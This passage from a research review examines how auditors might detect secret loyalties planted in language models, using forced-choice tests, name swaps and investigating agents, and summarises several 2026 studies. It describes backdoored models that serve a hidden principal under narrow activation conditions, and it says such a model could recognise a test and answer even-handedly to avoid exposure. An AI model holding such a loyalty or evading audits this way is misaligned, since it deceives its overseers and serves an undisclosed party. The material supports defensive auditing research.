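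Asking more questions can remove most of the leads that arise by chance. Retesting the flagged candidates with new questions would leave two or three false leads, and the principal would have a 64% chance of still being among the suspects. The auditor could instead set a stricter threshold from the start, flagging only results that a neutral candidate would produce once in 20,000 tests. This would cut the expected number of false leads to 0.05, but the auditor would need about 3.6 times as many questions per candidate to keep an 80% chance of flagging the principal.

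Neither method removes leads that reflect an ordinary preference. Slama and colleagues found stable preferences among 72 entities in models that nobody suspected of a loyalty. If a model ranks 200 of the 1,000 candidates above the panel because of its ordinary training data, even a perfect test will flag all 200. As in the audits of released models, the auditor therefore needs to compare the model with another, ideally the same model before the suspected tampering.

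### Looking for an unspecified behaviour

An auditor could skip the list and have a language model read the suspect model's replies for signs of manipulation. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this method in *Unknown Unknowns*. They defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", or covert patterns in a model's replies that steer users, including commercial and political manipulation. They collected small models' replies to 4,000 prompts. Half the replies were manipulative and half were ordinary, and they asked ten larger models to judge which were which.

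Depending on the version of the test, the judge received either a description of the manipulation it was looking for or only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The table shows average results for three of the judges. Its last column is calculated from those averages, assuming 1% of replies are manipulative.

| Judge | Told what to look for? | Manipulative replies missed | Ordinary replies flagged | Share of alarms that would be real |
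|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| o3 | Yes | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | No | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 7% | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 2% | 66% | 1% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies, and Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the ordinary ones. But most alarms would be false even with a description, because ordinary replies are so much more common. The calculation is:

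share of alarms that are real = (c × p) ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here c is the share of manipulative replies that the judge catches, f is the share of ordinary replies that it flags, and p is the share of all replies that are manipulative. When GPT-4.1 looked for excessive caution, c was 0.99 and f was 0.24. About 80% of its alarms were real in the balanced test, but this would fall to 18% if p were 5% and to 2% if p were 0.5%. (The paper gives the 2% figure for a p of 5%, but its counts of 5 real alarms and 243 false ones per 1,000 replies fit 0.5%.)

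The manipulation in this test was deliberately obvious, and each reply contained only one kind, so Srivastav and colleagues expect real audits to be harder. However, their judges had to decide from a single reply. Because a forced-choice audit starts from a list of names, it can combine hundreds of answers about each candidate and so use a much stricter threshold.

### What an investigating agent can find

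Some researchers have let an AI agent question the suspect model freely and work out what is wrong. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models for this purpose. They trained four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours, using four combinations of methods. One of the behaviours is a loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others include flattering the user, inventing citations and opposing AI regulation.

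The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew that each model had a hidden behaviour but not what it was. It could chat with the model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
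| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies that the agent's tool has begun for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, with its default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

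In the three most successful set-ups, another language model wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the best prompting tools overall. The honesty tool made the results worse because the models often output false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

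The gains varied widely across the four groups of models. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on two of the groups, which implies an average of about 31% on the other two. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

These figures cover all 14 behaviours, so the rate for the Russian loyalty could be higher or lower. That loyalty was also one of six behaviours the researchers used while developing the tools, which may have inflated its results. Because every model tested had a behaviour to find, the success rates do not measure false alarms. An agent that always makes ten guesses would also make ten about an ordinary model. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, and a stronger agent might well do better.

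An audit can find a name that nobody supplied, as happened with one of the other behaviours. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When the tool had the models write users' messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A forced choice between Anthropic and OpenAI might have missed the behaviour, because it depends on who the user is.

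Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. In one case, a tool pointed directly to competitive programming problems, where the model was cheating on tests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another, the agents read summaries that described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, and they mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

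This suggests that an agent could propose ten possible principals and the auditor could then compare them with a reference panel. With nine wrong names and a 5% error rate, the auditor would expect 0.45 false leads instead of 50. If the agent's list included the principal 58% of the time and the forced-choice test confirmed it 80% of the time, the audit would succeed in about 46% of cases. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has tested the combination.

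### Audits with and without the principal's name

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, directly measured how much knowing the principal's name helps an auditor. They audited models of three sizes, each with a secret loyalty to a particular politician that appeared only under narrow conditions. They varied what the auditor knew and used five methods with prompts written in advance, such as asking the model whom it served. Each method produced 30 replies per model at each level of knowledge, or 150 across the five methods.

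| What the auditor knew | Detections in the three loyal models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the principal's name | 3.3% to 6.0% |
| Everything | 4.7% to 16.7% |

Zero detections in 150 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The same methods found nothing in the untrained versions of the models at any level.

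Knowing whom the model served helped these methods more than knowing when it would act. Part of that advantage may come from the scoring, which counted a reply as a detection only if it identified the right principal, condition and behaviour. An auditor who named the politician in the prompt had already supplied the principal.

With full knowledge, Lamerton and Roger also ran a name swap on the middle-sized model, replacing the principal with each of four other politicians. The detection rate was 18% for the true principal (9 of 50 replies) and 4% to 8% for the others (2 to 4 of 50 replies each). The difference between the principal and any one politician at 8% could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between the principal and all four together, who had at most 14 detections in 200 replies, if the replies were independent.

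A single detection rate would have been misleading without these comparisons. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, which holds conversations with a model, and checked the transcripts by hand. With full knowledge, Petri drew loyal behaviour from the smallest loyal model in 40% of 20 conversations. But the untrained version gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, because the prompts were extreme and a small model may go along with them. An auditor who looked only at the untrained model could have concluded that it was loyal.

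The name swap also failed when Petri had the principal's name but not the activation condition. Petri's scores for the true principal were no different from its scores for the other four politicians, because the loyal behaviour appeared too rarely to reveal a difference.

### Loyalties confined to an activation condition

A general forced choice has the same weakness. Suppose a model has no ordinary preference between A and B but always picks A when its activation condition is present. If the condition is present in a share q of the auditor's prompts, then:

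share choosing A = 0.5 + 0.5 × q

If q is 1%, the model picks A 50.5% of the time. The auditor would need about 62,000 questions for an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split. If q is zero, no number of questions is enough. But if the auditor knows the condition and includes it in every prompt, the auditor needs only a handful of questions.

Repeating the questions in several settings helps only if the auditor examines each setting's results separately, because averaging them can hide the loyalty. Examining them separately means more tests and therefore more false leads. Testing a thousand candidates in 50 settings takes 50,000 tests, which would produce about 2,500 false leads at a 5% error rate.

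The condition may also be something no auditor would think to include, such as a random password. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, acknowledges that a loyalty with such a condition could escape detection even if the auditor's list includes the right principal, although monitoring the model in use would give some protection.

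Loyalties also differ in what the model does once the condition is met. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes models that take one action specified in advance, such as inserting a particular security flaw, from models that choose whatever action would best serve the principal. A model of the first kind might recommend the principal's rivals as often as other models do. Forced choice would detect its loyalty only if the specified action were choosing between names.

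Even a broad loyalty might not show in a forced choice if the model recognises the test. A question that lists a suspected principal with three rivals and allows only one name as an answer does not look much like ordinary use. To avoid exposure, a model could answer such questions even-handedly, then favour its principal in a long report where no one is comparing names.

### Favouring an actor and acting for it

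A model can think highly of a company without doing anything to advance its interests. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on how a model might come to have hidden goals, distinguishes three things that people might call loyalty. A model might promote the principal's interests, it might work harder or drop its usual limits when it believes the principal is giving the instructions, or it might have too high an opinion of the principal. A forced choice about which company is better mainly tests for the last.

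The essay suggests testing for special obedience by sending the model the same harmful request in each candidate's name and checking whether it complies more often for one of them. It adds that the prompts would have to be realistic, since a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass obvious versions of this test.

A small project by a developer who uses the name 2vane tries to separate liking from acting. 2vane, in *LoyalLens*, gives models decisions with two options and fits an equation to their answers:

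y = α + β × m + γ × c

Here y is how strongly the model prefers the option that favours the principal, and m is how much is at stake for the principal. α is the model's preference for the principal regardless of the stakes, and β is how much more the model favours the principal as the stakes rise. The last term adjusts for another feature of the decision.

This example, which is not from the project, shows why one forced-choice question cannot distinguish the two. The first model favors Company A and ignores the stakes (α = 1.39 in log-odds, β = 0). The second does not favor A but responds to the stakes (α = 0, β = 0.69).

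| What A stands to gain | First model picks A's option | Second model picks A's option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (m = 0) | 80% | 50% |
| A small contract (m = 1) | 80% | 67% |
| A large contract (m = 2) | 80% | 80% |

An auditor who asked only about large contracts would see the same 80% from both. The auditor has to ask about contracts of several sizes, and ask the same questions about a comparable company, because the size of a contract might affect whether it is a good decision, whichever company receives it.

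In LoyalLens, the models with a known loyalty favoured their principal, but did not favour it more when it had more to gain. The models had only 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and the principals were fictional, so this is preliminary evidence at best about what a large model loyal to a real government would do. Still, it fits Slama and colleagues' finding that preferences between entities changed the advice models gave but had little effect on how well they performed.

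By comparing the models' internal activity, the project could also separate each loyal model from a matched control without error, even on prompts that did not mention the principal. This does not solve the problem of finding an unknown principal, because the comparison needs a control model that differs only in the loyalty, which an auditor of a real system would rarely have. The pattern that identified loyalty to one principal also failed to identify loyalty to another, and 2vane claims only to detect loyalty one principal at a time.

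A participant in a July 2026 hackathon on secret loyalties tried the name swap on a supplied model with 7 billion parameters. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai* reports that the model denied any loyalty when asked directly. The model recommended regulatory scrutiny for the control company, but in identical business and legal scenarios it excused market concentration and softened its compliance advice for the target company.

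One would expect this pattern from a loyalty, but the post gives no counts and describes no test of an untrained model. Ordinary associations with the two names could have produced the same difference. The model also played down security flaws in fictional software, which a small model might do without any loyalty.

No published study appears to have run a standard forced-choice test between named actors on models with a known secret loyalty. The two-option decisions in LoyalLens come closest. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an auditing agent looks for a preference that researchers have planted in a model, such as a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. One version of the agent's instructions relies on offering the model choices. The agent must name the exact preference, so "the model seems to like animals" counts as a failure. However, a preference for owls is not a loyalty, and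 the agent has to think of the options itself.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models. Researchers could have the models that favour Russia choose between Russia and similar countries, in policy discussions and elsewhere, and put the same questions to the original model. The results would show how often forced choice detects a real loyalty and how often it raises a false alarm, neither of which is currently known.

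### How many principals are plausible?

Researchers disagree about whether auditors could check every plausible principal. The case for doing so is that a planted loyalty, unlike an accidental goal, has a chosen beneficiary. Kwon argues that the list, from states to terrorist organisations, is long but finite, and that auditors can start with the candidates that are most able to tamper with a model and would be most dangerous if they succeeded.

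*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* goes further and describes the list as short, made up of employees of AI companies, government officials and others in the supply chain. It also notes that some tests are easy to repeat for many names. For example, an auditor with access to a model's output probabilities could prompt the model with "my secret loyalty is to" and see whether any name is unusually likely to follow. Lamerton and Roger had their models complete a similar sentence and never got a correct answer without supplying the principal's name, but they sampled text rather than comparing the probabilities of different names.

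The best argument on the other side is that even a short list of names can require many tests. Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor has to test every principal with every activation condition, and they suggest about 20 conversations for each combination. With 50 conditions, that is 25,000 conversations for 25 principals and a million for 1,000. They consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad set of possibilities, and recommend using knowledge of likely threats to narrow the search. Kwon also accepts that checking for loyalty to one principal takes much more effort than checking whether one suspected trigger word works.

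The list of candidate principals may be hard to write. *AI Integrity* (2026) names four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems. An insider may act out of ideology or a personal grievance, or because a foreign government has recruited them, so auditors can know who had access without knowing whom the model would serve. Terrorists might not need access, since they could plant harmful text in public datasets. A principal can also be a role, such as president of the United States, and tests that use the current president's name might miss a loyalty to the office.

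The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of loyalty. If a loyalty is active in most conversations, an automated audit could test a long list of names, since even 1,000 candidates need only 400,000 one-word answers in the earlier example. If the loyalty depends on a narrow condition, the main difficulty is finding that condition, and cutting the list from 1,000 names to 25 still leaves the auditor guessing when the model would act.

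Auditors can account for both problems when they interpret a clean result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, a 70% chance that the auditor's list includes the principal, and a 60% chance that the test detects a principal on the list. The audit would detect 42% of loyalties. If it finds nothing, and follow-up tests have ruled out any false leads, the chance that the model has a loyalty falls from 1% to about 0.6%. If every plausible loyalty required a password that the auditor did not have, the chance would stay at 1%.
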